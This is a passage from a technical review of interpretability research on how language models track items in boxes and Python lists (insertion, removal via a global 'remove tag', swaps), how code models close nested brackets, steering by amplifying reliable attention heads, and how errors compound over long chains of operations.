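$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

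The first term is a bell curve centred on the target position, $i_P$, and is widest when that position is in the middle of the list. The other two terms each raise the score of a single candidate, since a square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The "lexical" term raises the item that appears with the word in the question, and the "reflexive" term raises an item to which the model already has a direct pointer. In Gemma-2-2B, this formula reproduced the model's predictions with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than spreading the probability evenly.

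The model needs the direct pointer when an item comes before its container. In "The apple is in Box 0", the vector at "apple" can't contain the box number, so the model can't find the apple by searching the objects for that number. All of Tang and colleagues' prompts have this order. In `xs = [3, 8, 6]` the variable name comes first, so a model could use the lexical route more easily. For long lists, the wide bell curve predicts mistakes where the model names a neighbour of the right item, mostly in the middle of the list.

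### The circuit for adding an object

Suppose Box 1 starts with a peach, a later instruction is "Put the watch into Box 1", and the prompt ends with a question about what Box 1 contains. Tang and colleagues traced separately how CodeLlama-13B finds the peach and the watch. Using path patching with a second prompt that named different objects, they first identified the heads that directly affect the probability of the watch or the peach, then the heads that feed those, and so on back through the network.

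The search produced four groups of heads for each object, matching the groups in the earlier LLaMA-7B circuit. In the order in which information flows, they are:

| Group | Where it acts | What it attends to | What it contributes | Heads for the peach | Heads for the watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | earlier mention of the box number, early layers | the phrase containing the object | the object's position, for Group C | 10 | 21 |
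| C | box number in the last sentence, middle layers | the earlier box number | the position, for Group B | 25 | 40 |
| B | last token, middle layers | box number in the last sentence | the position, for Group A | 26 | 20 |
| A | last token, later layers | the object itself | a higher logit for the object | 45 | 37 |

A Group D head acts at the "1" in "Put the watch into Box 1" and records which object in the prompt belongs there. When the model reaches the "1" in the last sentence, Group C attends to that earlier "1" and copies the object's position. Group B moves the position to the last token, and Group A uses it to attend to "watch" and promote that word. The "put" instruction adds another place from which the model can later retrieve an object, but the circuit never writes a new list of contents for Box 1.

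The circuits for the peach and the watch share many heads in Groups A and B but few in C and D. Different heads can still do the same job, so the researchers exchanged one group at a time between the circuits and checked whether the objects still ranked at the top. Exchanging Group D did the least harm, even though its two versions shared few heads. They take this to mean that both versions bind objects to box numbers. The argument holds only if the circuit fails without Group D, since exchanging an unimportant group would also do little harm. In Gemma-2-2B, Groups A and B again overlapped most, and every group except C could replace its counterpart.

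The two circuits also use the same internal format for position. To show this, Tang and colleagues patched the last token between prompts like these:

| | Donor prompt | Receiving prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Opening description | cake in Box 3, orange in Box 1 | apple in Box 1, jade in Box 2 |
| Changes | put pear in Box 1, put pin in Box 3 | put map in Box 3, put photo in Box 1 |
| Correct contents of Box 1 | orange, pear | apple, photo |
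| Objects favoured after the patch | – | jade, map |

In the donor prompt, the answers are the second object described and the first object put in a box. Patching in the middle layers made the model favour the objects in those positions in the receiving prompt, although neither is in Box 1. Patching in later layers carried over the donor's own objects, orange and pear. As in the stories about drinks, the pointer comes first and the content later.

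To find the part of the vector that carries the position, they then broke the vectors down into their main directions of variation and trained a mask to keep only the directions needed to transfer the described object's position. These directions transferred the inserted object's position just as well. A mask trained on the inserted object also worked for the described one, and the directions the two masks selected overlapped strongly around layers 15 to 25. So CodeLlama uses partly different heads to bind an inserted object, but it passes on the object's position in the same form as for an object that was there from the start.

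An ablation supports the role of the box number in this binding. The researchers trained probes to tell whether an object was in a box, had left it, or had never been there, then erased the directions the probes had learned. Erasing them in early layers at the box number in the "put" phrase made the model omit the inserted object but still name the original one. Erasing them at the inserted object's own token often made the model omit the original object as well, and in about 80% of the errors it named an object next to the correct one. Removal depends instead on a tag at the removed object's token.

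### What the insertion circuit leaves out

Part of the success on inserted objects may come merely from their appearing in the prompt. Tang and colleagues compared prompts with and without a "put" phrase and found that the new object's logit rose even when it went into a box other than the one queried. The logit rose less than when the object went into the queried box, but the object's rank among all tokens improved by a similar amount. A test of insertion therefore needs prompts that also put other objects into other containers. An equivalent Python prompt would include both `xs.append(5)` and `ys.append(7)` before the query for `xs`.

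The circuit also explains only the first object the model names. On prompts with one "put" phrase, CodeLlama's first token was a correct object 91% of the time, but its full answer was correct only 19% of the time. Of the objects it named, 91% were correct, but it named only 66% of those in the box. It tended to name either the original contents or the inserted ones, rarely both. Gemma-2-2B gave a complete answer 1% of the time. The patching experiments used only prompts with a correct first token, so they can't explain why the model stops too soon or fails to go back for the rest.

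The position in this circuit is the order in which the prompt mentions the objects. For append(5) on [3, 8, 6], that is also the order of the new list, so a model that retrieved the items in that order would correctly print [3, 8, 6, 5]. For insert(0, 5), it would print the same list, which is wrong because the 5 must come first. Running both calls on the same list and patching the position signal before the model prints the first item would show whether a code model adjusts that signal for the operation or uses a different mechanism to insert at the front.

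## Interventions in pretrained models: removing an item

Patching works well for insertion because the inserted object appears in the answer, whereas a removed object is absent from it. Suppose Box 0 holds an apple and a cake, and the prompt then includes "Remove the apple from Box 0". The correct answer is "cake", which the model could retrieve with the same heads it uses when the prompt removes nothing. Tracing those heads would not reveal how the model excluded the apple.

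Activation patching also needs a second prompt for comparison. To study insertion, Tang and colleagues could put a different object into the box. But if the book is in Box 2, the instruction "Remove the book from Box 0" is impossible. Adding a book to Box 0 makes the removal possible, but the two prompts then differ in their opening descriptions as well as in the removal.

Tang and colleagues therefore studied removal less directly. They measured how a removal changes each object's logit, trained probes to find where the model records the removal, and erased what the probes had found.

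On prompts with a single removal, CodeLlama-13B's first token was correct 84% of the time, but its full answer was correct only 32% of the time. It listed 83% of the objects in the box, but only 54% of the objects it listed belonged there. It listed too many objects after a removal, whereas it had listed too few after an insertion. It listed either the box's original contents, including the removed object, or the remaining objects plus objects from neighbouring boxes.

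### Suppression that reaches other boxes

To measure the effect of a removal, the researchers compared an object's logit in two prompts that differed only by the removal sentence. They always removed the first object listed in a box. Models tend to name objects in the order of the prompt, so the first token of the answer has to change if the model processes the removal. The researchers kept only prompts for which the model's first token was correct.

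In CodeLlama, adding a removal sentence raised the logits of most objects in the prompt, probably because it made object names in general more likely. The removed object's logit stayed about the same on average, which is enough to suppress it relative to the others because output probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

The researchers then placed the apple and the cake in Box 1, removed the apple from Box 1, and asked about Box 0. If the model tracked each box separately, this removal should have affected the apple no differently from the other objects outside Box 0. But the apple again fell in the ranking relative to the other objects. It fell less than when the removal was from the queried box, so the model partly accounts for which box the sentence mentions.

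Without worked examples in the prompt, CodeLlama suppressed a removed object more strongly when its box was close to the queried box in the opening description. Adding two worked examples largely eliminated this pattern in CodeLlama but not in Gemma-2-9B.

Most of the other Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models the researchers tested also suppressed objects removed from other boxes. Training on code is probably not the cause, because Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which the researchers list as having no code pretraining, also showed the effect. Llama-2-7B, also on that list, did not show it clearly.

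The strength of the suppression did not explain which prompts CodeLlama got wrong. The change in the removed object's logit was about the same whether the first token was right or wrong, and the object fell slightly less in the ranking when the token was right. So CodeLlama's ordinary removal errors probably have another cause.

### Where the model records a removal

Tang and colleagues suspected that the model marks a removed object with a "remove tag", a signal that makes the model less likely to name the object later. To look for this tag, they trained a probe for each of the 700 object-box combinations to classify the object as absent from the box, present in it, or removed from it. One set of probes read the vector at the object's name, and another read the vector at the box number. Almost every combination is "absent", so they focused on accuracy for the object and box in the current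 phrase.

This accuracy was high at both tokens in roughly layers 5 to 10, and higher at the box number. Most errors at the object's name came from moves. After "Move the apple in Box 1 to Box 2", the apple is removed from Box 1 and present in Box 2, but at the word "apple" neither box number has appeared yet. Without moves, the probes at the object's name were almost perfect.

A probe could achieve that result by detecting the word "Remove" just before the object. In "Put the watch into Box 1", the vector at "watch" cannot encode the box number, which comes later. The probe for whether the watch is in Box 1 can still correctly predict "present" by detecting that the watch is being put somewhere. High accuracy at the object's name therefore shows that the vector there encodes the kind of operation, not the box.

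Accuracy at the box number fell steadily for phrases later in the prompt, while accuracy at the object's name stayed fairly stable. So a removal near the end of a long prompt leaves a weaker signal at its box number than one near the beginning. Later text cannot weaken the signal, because a decoder's vector at a token depends only on that token and the text before it.

The tags also don't form a running record. After "Remove the apple from Box 1. Remove the banana from Box 2", a full record at the "2" would include both removals. Probes trained to read such a record scored close to the 33% expected from guessing.

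### Erasing the tag

To find out which of these signals the model uses, the researchers erased them one layer at a time and let the model generate its answer. They subtracted from the vector everything the probe could read, which for a three-way probe is several directions. They used 100 prompts per operation, all of which the model had originally answered correctly. In the apple and cake example, the erasure counted as a success if the model named the apple again and still named the cake.

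Erasing the signal at the object's name in early layers often brought the removed object back. Erasing it at the box number did not, even though the probes read it better there. Erasing it at the box number across many layers at once, reversing it, and strengthening the "present" signal there also failed. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. For insertion, by contrast, the model does rely on the "present" signal at the box number.

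The location of the tag helps explain why suppression affects other boxes. In "Remove the apple from Box 0", the model processes "apple" before "0", so the tag at "apple" cannot specify the box. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model removes objects globally, by suppressing the name everywhere. Local removal would undo only the link between the apple and Box 0.

They treat a move as a removal plus an insertion, with a remove tag at the object's name and a "present" signal at the destination box's number. The results of erasing each signal supported this. But a global tag should also make the model less likely to name the object in its new box, so the "present" signal must outweigh the tag whenever the model does so. The experiment can't show how often that happens, because it included only prompts the model had answered correctly.

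Tang and colleagues also suggest that tags weakening over a long prompt could explain why writing out intermediate steps helps models, since each step covers a shorter stretch of text. This explanation is more plausible for insertion, which uses the signal at the box number, than for removal. The tag that matters for removal stays stable, and erasing it worked about equally well wherever the removal came in the prompt.

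### Correct answers by luck

The original box prompts cannot distinguish global from local removal, because each object appears in only one box, so suppressing it everywhere gives the same answers as removing it from that box. For example, a model that suppresses "apple" everywhere correctly completes "The apple and the cake are in Box 0. Remove the apple from Box 0. Box 0 contains the" with "cake".

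Suppose one pill is alone in Box 0 and another is with a jar in Box 3. The prompt removes the pill from Box 0, and the model then has to name the contents of Box 3. The correct answer is the jar and the pill, but a model that suppresses "pill" everywhere names only the jar.

The researchers tested this prediction and two others with 300 prompts each. "Omitted" is the share of answers that wrongly left out the object. "Restored" is the share of those failures in which erasing the tag at the single layer that worked best brought the object back.

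| Test | Omitted, CodeLlama-13B | Omitted, Llama-3.1-70B | Restored, CodeLlama-13B | Restored, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from Box 0 when it is in Box 3, then ask about Box 3 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Remove the pill from Box 0 when Box 3 also has one, then ask about Box 3 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, put it in Box 0, then ask about Box 0 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

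CodeLlama often leaves objects out of its answers even when the prompt contains no removal, so the remove tag does not explain every omission. The researchers report no control for this, but the repairs give a better idea of how much the tag matters. In the two-pill test, the model omitted the pill in 56% of its answers, and erasing the tag restored it in 73% of those, so the tag made a difference in about 41% of all prompts. The same calculation gives about 55% for the misplaced hat and 15% for the returned peach.

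Another weakness of the hat test is that its instruction is ambiguous. Someone who reads "Remove the hat from Box 0" when the hat is in Box 3 might reasonably assume that the speaker got the box number wrong and meant to remove the hat, so omitting it is a sensible response. The two-pill prompt doesn't have this ambiguity, so it is stronger evidence for global removal.

The low repair rate for the peach suggests a problem with the order of events. The correct answer depends on "put" coming after "remove", and erasing the tag doesn't supply that information. Erasing the tag after an ordinary removal also makes the model name an object that is gone, so using this repair would require knowing beforehand which removals the model handles wrongly.

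### Does a larger model avoid the problem?

Llama-3.1-70B omitted the returned peach in at most four of the 300 prompts (a rate of 0.01), so its repair rate of 0.50 means little. In that test, it named 99% of the objects it should have named, and 97% of the objects it named were correct.

But the same model omitted the pill in 27% of cases and the hat in 49%, so it had not simply replaced global removal with local removal. One untested explanation is that it was better at letting a later "put" override an earlier tag. That would solve the peach problem but not the other two, where no later sentence mentions the object.

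The comparison also can't show that size made the difference. CodeLlama-13B is an older model with extra training on code, while Llama-3.1-70B comes from a later generation with different training data. Running the three tests on models of several sizes from one generation would separate the effect of size from these other differences. Neither model is close to the best of late 2026, and the tests don't cover models that write out their reasoning.

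### The missing circuit

The researchers could not trace the route from the remove tag to the lower logit. The model might pass on the removed object's position, as it does for inserted objects. To test this, they patched parts of the removal sentence between prompts that removed objects in different positions. If the signal were positional, a patch should have made the model treat the orange listed first as removed instead of the apple, and so name the apple. Even patching the whole sentence produced this answer only about 15% of the time, so position may contribute but is not the main signal.

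Models might also remove an item through "negative mover heads", which lower the logits of the tokens they attend to. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) refers to earlier work on these heads. If such a head at the end of the prompt attended to the tagged word "apple", it would make "apple" less likely whichever box the question was about. This would fit global removal, but nobody has shown that models use such heads in the box task.

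Negation also resembles removal because the model must avoid an answer that the prompt brings up. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compares prompts with and without a negation in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Giving five attention heads the outputs they had without the negation moved the model's preference 21.4% of the way back towards the original answer, compared with an average of 2.1% for random sets of heads. For one of these heads, restoring only what it read from the answer tokens raised the original answer's probability by about 14%. So some heads help suppress an answer, but each may have only a small effect.

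Suppression may be only a secondary mechanism. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, the models mostly built a new representation of the negated concept and suppressed the original one to a lesser extent. Attention first carried information about "not" to the word it negates. A remove tag could form similarly, with attention carrying information about "Remove" to the object's name.

A search for heads that only suppress could also fail because many heads both promote and suppress words. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examines factual questions with several correct answers, where a model has to produce new answers without repeating earlier ones. Most heads contributed moderately to both, and heads that did more of one tended to do more of the other. If item removal works the same way, ablating a head could weaken the correct answer as well as the suppression.

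Suppressing a word also differs from erasing it from the model's internal state. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) finds that probes can recover a concept more easily when the prompt tells the model to avoid it than when the prompt never mentions it, even if the instruction describes the concept without naming it. Finding the apple with a probe after its removal therefore does not prove that the model ignored the instruction.

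### Swapping without naming the objects

No independent group appears to have repeated the removal experiments. The closest follow-up, *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026), studied swaps in four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. In the paper's example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The prompt then swaps the items of Box S and Box R and asks what Box R contains.

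Global suppression can't solve this task, because both objects remain and only their boxes change. The model could write a new record of all three boxes after the swap, or it could keep the original record and redirect the search at question time, so that a question about Box R leads to the object first listed with Box S.

Their evidence favours redirection. Patching the full stop after the swap sentence mainly affected the answer about one box, while patching the end of the prompt had a stronger effect on the answers about all three. In Gemma-2-9B, they also patched in the attention patterns of a small group of heads from a donor prompt whose answer was the object in the first position, an egg. This raised the logit of the rabbit, the object in that position in the receiving prompt, by 6.79, but raised the logit of the egg by only 0.26. The heads therefore determine which position the model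 retrieves from, rather than encoding a particular word to output.

A circuit of 38 of the model's 672 heads answered 89% of the swap questions correctly, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. The other models also redirected the search, though the Llama models relied more on the keys and less on the queries.

Oh and Demberg agree with Tang and colleagues that models resolve a change mainly when the question comes, but they find an update that applies to particular boxes. The wording of the tasks may explain the difference, because "Swap the items of Box S and Box R" does not name the objects and so has no object token that could hold a tag. Oh and Demberg did not test "put" or "remove" and list both as future work.

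### What this predicts for Python

If a code model used the same global suppression for Python values, it should make the errors below. `discard` removes a value from a set if it is present and otherwise does nothing.

| Starting contents | Operation | Correct printout | With 8 suppressed everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| `xs = [3, 8, 6, 8]` | `xs.remove(8)` | `xs`: [3, 6, 8] | [3, 6] |
| `xs = [8, 3]`, `ys = [8, 6]` | `xs.remove(8)` | `ys`: [8, 6] | [6] |
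| `xs = [3, 8, 6]` | `xs.remove(8)`, then `xs.append(8)` | `xs`: [3, 6, 8] | [3, 6] |
| `xs = {3, 6}`, `ys = {8, 5}` | `xs.discard(8)` | `ys`: {8, 5} | {5} |

No published study appears to have tested these predictions directly, and they may fail because of word order. In all of Tang and colleagues' prompts, the object comes before the box number. In `xs.remove(8)`, the list name comes first, so a tag at the 8 could specify that only `xs` loses it. That could prevent the errors involving `ys`, but it wouldn't help with [3, 8, 6, 8], where both copies are in the same list. Reversing the English wording to "From Box 0, remove the pill" would be a simple test of whether word order matters.

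The prediction applies even less directly to deletion by position. An example in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) starts with [94, 89, 79, 60, 41, 48] and deletes the item at index 4 twice. The first deletion removes 41 and the second removes 48, but neither instruction contains the number it removes. The same is true of pop(). A model would have to work out which item to remove before it could tag it. Alternatively, it could redirect its search, as in the swap task.

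*Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* provides indirect evidence on how models handle duplicates, because its array deletions remove only the first occurrence of a value. The benchmark draws its numbers at random from 0 to 100. If it applies no further filter, a value chosen from a 25-item list has a duplicate about 21% of the time, so a model that deleted every copy would fail about six of 30 long problems. GPT-4.1 solved all of them without writing out any steps, so it probably does not delete every copy. Llama-3.3 70B solved only 44%, but the published scores don't separate lists with duplicates from the rest, so it is unclear whether deleting every copy caused any of its errors.

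A direct test would have to look past the first item of the output. For remove(8) on [3, 8, 6, 8], the answer starts with 3 whether the model deletes the first 8, the last 8, both or neither. The second item shows whether it deleted the first 8. If the model has correctly written 3 and 6, the next token distinguishes local removal (only the first 8) from global removal (both). A comma allows the remaining 8 to follow, while a closing bracket ends the list without it.

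## Circuits in code models for closing brackets

To close the brackets in an unfinished line of Python, a model has to read a stack but doesn't have to change it. In `print(list([2`, three brackets are open, and the last one opened has to close first, so the line must continue with `]))`. The model needs both the number of open brackets, called the stack depth, and the type of each one. If they are all round, as in nested calls to `str`, `list` and `set`, the stack depth is enough. Small transformers trained on brackets can represent the stack depth without using it.

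### Several brackets in one token

CodeLlama's tokenizer has single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, and it splits longer runs. After `print(str(str(12`, the correct next token is `)))`, so the model has to predict all three brackets at once. It could in principle write `)` three times, but *Failure by Interference* reports that models rarely succeed when they depart from the tokenizer's grouping. A correct first token therefore usually completes the answer, whereas a printed list usually needs more tokens.

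After `print(str(str(str(str(str(1`, which has six open brackets, the model should first write `))))` to close the four innermost calls, and its next token should be `))`. It could find that token by subtracting the four closed brackets from the six opened ones, or by finding the innermost call that is still open. That call is the second in the line, so two brackets are missing.

A closing bracket also isn't always the only legal continuation. After `print(str(1`, the model could add another digit to the number. Miller and colleagues therefore put a comment above each line, such as "#print a string 12", to make the intended number clear. The same ambiguity explains much of Pythia-1B's low score on strings with four kinds of bracket. Ji and colleagues measured its accuracy at 59.5%, but 77% of its errors were opening brackets that were also legal there. Among the four closing brackets alone,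 it ranked the right one first at 86% of positions.

### How CodeLlama-7b arrives at the token

Miller and colleagues tested CodeLlama-7b on 168 prompts with 2 to 12 opening parentheses. The model was correct on all 56 prompts that required two closing parentheses in the final token and all 28 that required four, but only 76.2% of the 84 that required three. All 20 errors were on prompts with nine to eleven opening parentheses, while the prompts that required four closing parentheses had at most eight. The errors therefore seem to come from nesting depth rather than the number of brackets in the answer.

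The researchers used the logit lens to see when the right token emerges. This method multiplies a vector from an intermediate layer by the output matrix, as if the vector came from the last layer. The model has 32 layers, numbered from 0. For two closing parentheses, the right token typically entered the top ten at layer 18 and ranked first at layer 25. For three or four parentheses, it ranked first only in the final layers.

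The model may have worked out the depth earlier, in a form that the output matrix can't read. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used probes to read bracket depth from a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, as it processed real Python functions. The probes came within one percentage point of their best accuracy 55% of the way through the layers. This is only weak support, because most tokens in those functions have shallow nesting and the probes were already 85.9% accurate at the input layer.

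Miller and colleagues also compared how much each attention and feed-forward layer favoured the right token over one with the wrong number of brackets. Both types contributed, but attention layers contributed as much or more, especially when the answer had three or four brackets. The largest contributions against the right token came from feed-forward layers when the answer had two or three brackets.

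Two attention heads stood out, head 0 in layer 30 and head 24 in layer 27. Both attend mainly to the name of the innermost function whose bracket is still open. Head 0 then promotes the correct number of closing brackets, while head 24 always promotes two. Head 24 therefore helps when the answer is two but hurts when it is three or four, even though it attends to the right function name.

The researchers interpret the attention pattern as keeping track of how many brackets are already closed. The pattern shows that the heads find the right call, but not how they get from that call to a number. The researchers also didn't ablate or patch either head, so they measured the heads' direct effect on the logits but not how much the model depends on them.

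### A bracket counter traced in full

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) traced a bracket circuit in much finer detail. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. One task was to close a list with `]` or `]]`, depending on whether the list was nested.

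The circuit works in three steps. The token `[` first activates a detector. An attention head in layer 2 then averages this detector over all the tokens so far, which gives roughly

$$\text{depth signal} \approx \frac{\text{number of opening brackets}}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

Finally, a head in layer 4 promotes `]]` if the signal exceeds a threshold. This is a crude substitute for a stack, because one opening bracket in 10 tokens gives the same signal as two in 20, although only the second list may be nested.

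The researchers used this description to predict errors. They expected an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list to raise the signal, and it made the model write `]]`. They expected a long nested list to dilute the signal, and the model switched to `]` as such lists grew. Ordinary transformers of similar ability also made the dilution error, so sparse training isn't the cause. If a code model used this method to print a long nested list after an `append`, it could get every item right and still fail exact match because of the final bracket.

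Another circuit in their models tracks the kind of delimiter, so that a string closes with the same quotation mark that opened it. One neuron marks where the opening quote is, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the quote and copies the second to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

### Reliable heads that lose the vote

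In *Failure by Interference*, the researchers looked for such good and bad influences in seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Their prompts all followed one template, such as "#print the string 454" above the line `print(str(str(454`, with one to four brackets to close. They treated the model's final logits as a sum of separate contributions:

$$\text{logit}(t) \approx \sum_c h_c \cdot u_t$$

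Here $h_c$ is the vector that component $c$ adds at the last token, and $u_t$ is the column of the output matrix for token $t$. A component counts as correct on a prompt if its contribution ranks the right token at least as high as the other three bracket tokens. The researchers called a component sound if it was at least 70% accurate for two or more different bracket counts.

Of CodeLlama-7b's 1,024 attention heads, 27 reached 70% accuracy for one number of brackets, six for two numbers, and only one for all four. That one was head 0 in layer 30, which Miller and colleagues had singled out. It was almost 100% accurate, compared with an average of 96% for the whole model. None of the other six models had a head that reached 70% for all four numbers.

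Each feed-forward neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by a positive or negative number, so it can promote only the tokens at one end of the vector's token ranking or those at the other. One CodeLlama neuron promotes `)` when its multiplier is negative and both `)))` and `))))` when it is positive. Most heads and neurons were similarly unselective, and none promoted a token only when it was correct.

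Many weaker components can therefore outweigh a reliable head. Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit difference between `))))` and `)))`, and ten other components each subtract 0.4. The total is −1, and the model writes one bracket too few. If we multiply the head's output by 1.5, it adds 4.5 and the total becomes 0.5, so the model writes the correct number of brackets.

This picture assumes that contributions simply add up. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other in five of seven major open models. A component that lowers the right token's logit may therefore be correcting an overshoot from the previous layer rather than causing an error.

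### Amplifying the reliable heads

RASteer, the steering method described in the example, ranks heads first by how many different bracket counts they handle and then by how selectively they promote the right token. It multiplies the outputs of the top-ranked heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0, which the researchers chose using separate development prompts. It amplifies the same heads at every token position and for every bracket count, because in practice nobody would know the answer beforehand.

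All seven models were at least 99% accurate with one or two closing brackets, and steering didn't affect their accuracy. The table shows their accuracy with three and four brackets, and the result of amplifying up to 60 heads.

| Model | Three brackets, before | Four brackets, before | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | about 100% for three, little gain for four |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | about 100% for both |
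| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | about 100% for both |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | about 100% for both |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% | about 100% for both |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% | about 100% for both |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% | about 100% for both |

In GPT-2 XL, amplifying five attention heads raised accuracy with three brackets from 0% to 100%, while amplifying 60 feed-forward neurons had no effect.

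These jumps are less impressive than they look, because the 150 test prompts for each number of brackets differ only in a three-digit number. A model that gets one wrong is likely to get nearly all of them wrong, so moving from 0% to 100% may amount to correcting a single repeated mistake. The researchers acknowledge that synthetic data may have exaggerated the method's effectiveness. They didn't test the method on the deeper nesting that caused CodeLlama's errors in the earlier study.

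They checked for damage to general coding ability with HumanEval, which has 164 problems. With 20 heads amplified, CodeLlama went from 30.48% to 29.87% (one fewer problem solved), Pythia from 10.36% to 10.97% (one more), and Llama2 from 11.58% to 17.07% (nine more). Amplifying up to 60 heads lowered the CodeLlama and Pythia scores by 1 to 1.5%. Amplifying a small number of these heads therefore does little harm, but it isn't clear that Llama2's gain came from closing brackets more accurately.

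### Interference or a missing mechanism?

Amplifying the same heads with RASteer gave the right answer for all four numbers of brackets, so those heads must carry information about which number is correct. If the model had no mechanism for counting four brackets, amplifying its heads could still make it write `))))` more often, but it would then also write `))))` where fewer brackets are needed. The correct answers across all four numbers are the best evidence in the study that the mechanism was already there and that other components outweighed it.

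Amplifying heads can lower accuracy even when those heads are important for the task. In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying the top ten heads gave about 100% accuracy with four brackets. Also amplifying five heads that patching had identified as important at earlier tokens reduced accuracy to 4%.

The opposite experiment removes the components that seem to cause the error. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with tasks that models solve in written steps. On one task, removing any one of four heads from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised the probability of the right token by about 0.6 on average at the points where the model had gone wrong. After the repair, 14 of the 15 most important heads were the same as in predictions that had been right from the start. This overlap suggests that removing the faulty head let the usual mechanism produce the right token.

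Probes alone can't settle the question. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) compares five models on counting how often a token repeats. Probes could read the count in all five, but only two models gave the right answer. In the other three, a feed-forward block at a particular layer overwrote the count, and a wrong answer then ranked above the right one. Locating that layer is much stronger evidence of interference than the probes' success.

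Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that models often count how many times a letter appears in a word, then suppress the count in late layers. Yet the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" regardless of the word. A probe might compute the count from information about the word's letters that the model itself never combines.

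A failed repair is also hard to interpret. RASteer left GPT-2 XL at 0% on addition and subtraction, as we would expect if the model had no mechanism for them. But it raised Pythia's accuracy on multiplication from 14.41% to 34.66%, and GPT-2 Small's failure with four brackets remains unexplained. GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium each have one head that is accurate with four brackets, yet steering repaired only GPT-2 Medium. The null results therefore show only that RASteer didn't find a usable mechanism.

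Repairing an error doesn't prove what caused it. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) restored the missing behaviour in 19 of 30 test conditions by transplanting a working internal state, but treats this only as evidence of what the transplant can do. An existing mechanism can also fail without interference. For example, a remove tag that suppresses an object in every box causes errors because it applies too widely, even when no competing signals outweigh it.

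### How much a circuit leaves out

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Loop Control-Flow Generation* chose five heads by ranking all of Gemma-2 2B's heads on their direct contribution to the logits. These five recovered 25.4% of the logit gap for `break`, leaving about three-quarters to other heads, feed-forward layers or interactions between them.

For `continue`, the recovery was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the small change observed came from the logit of `break`, not `continue`. A method that finds part of the mechanism for one keyword can therefore miss almost all of it for another that appears in the same places in a program. This problem could also affect *Failure by Interference*, which ranks components by their direct contributions too, although its steering experiments did change the answers.

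Bracket circuits can reproduce much more of a model's behaviour, but their size varies widely. *Failure by Interference* also used patching to find the heads needed to recover at least 90% of the right token's logit advantage over a corrupted prompt, counting a head separately at each token position. CodeLlama needed only five heads for three closing brackets but 152 for four, while GPT-2 XL needed 8,179 for two. Even the five-head circuit is far from a complete account, because the paper left all 32 of CodeLlama's feed-forward layers in place.

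## Long chains of operations: where the errors come from

A program usually changes a list many times, and an error rate that hardly matters for one operation can ruin a long chain of them. Suppose a model applies each operation correctly with probability $p$, its errors are independent, and any error makes the final answer wrong. It then gets a chain of $n$ operations right with probability $p^n$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the "horizon length", the number of steps at which the success rate drops to a chosen level $s$:

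$$H_s(p) = \left\lceil \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} \right\rceil$$

Half of all runs have failed after about 69 steps if $p$ is 0.99, and after about 693 if $p$ is 0.999. When $p$ is this close to 1, the horizon is nearly proportional to $1/(1-p)$. A model with a tenth of the error rate can therefore handle chains about ten times as long, although its score on single steps rises by less than one percentage point.

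The formula multiplies probabilities like the one for a printed list, but each factor now covers a whole operation, and the assumptions are less likely to hold. For example, an error in a list can disappear. If a model appends 7 instead of 5 and the next call is pop(), that call removes the 7 and the final list is correct.

Problems also differ in difficulty, which makes average accuracy fall more slowly than the formula predicts. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models written arithmetic procedures in which each step combined two earlier results. Average accuracy was 63% for 5-step procedures and 20% for 95-step procedures. If errors were independent and equally likely everywhere, the 5-step score would imply an accuracy of about 0.02% at 95 steps. But the average covers both weak and strong models, and it includes multiplication and division,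 on which accuracy was about 35 percentage points lower than on addition and subtraction. The easier cases keep the average up after the harder ones fail. To test the formula, researchers need to follow one model on one task.

### Accuracy that falls faster than the formula

In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this with five leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used three tasks of adjustable length $N$. The first was to replace every letter in a string with the next letter of a small alphabet, so that ADBAA becomes BACBB. The second was to add two $N$-digit numbers. The third was to multiply strings of Pauli operators, which are symbols from quantum mechanics, while keeping track of an overall factor.

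None of these tasks involves a data structure, and the letter task isn't really a chain, because no letter affects the others. It is closer to printing a long list with a small change to every item.

Accuracy fell faster than $p^N$ for all 19 combinations of model and task. A mixture of easy and hard problems can't explain this, since it would slow the fall. Hou and colleagues describe the results with

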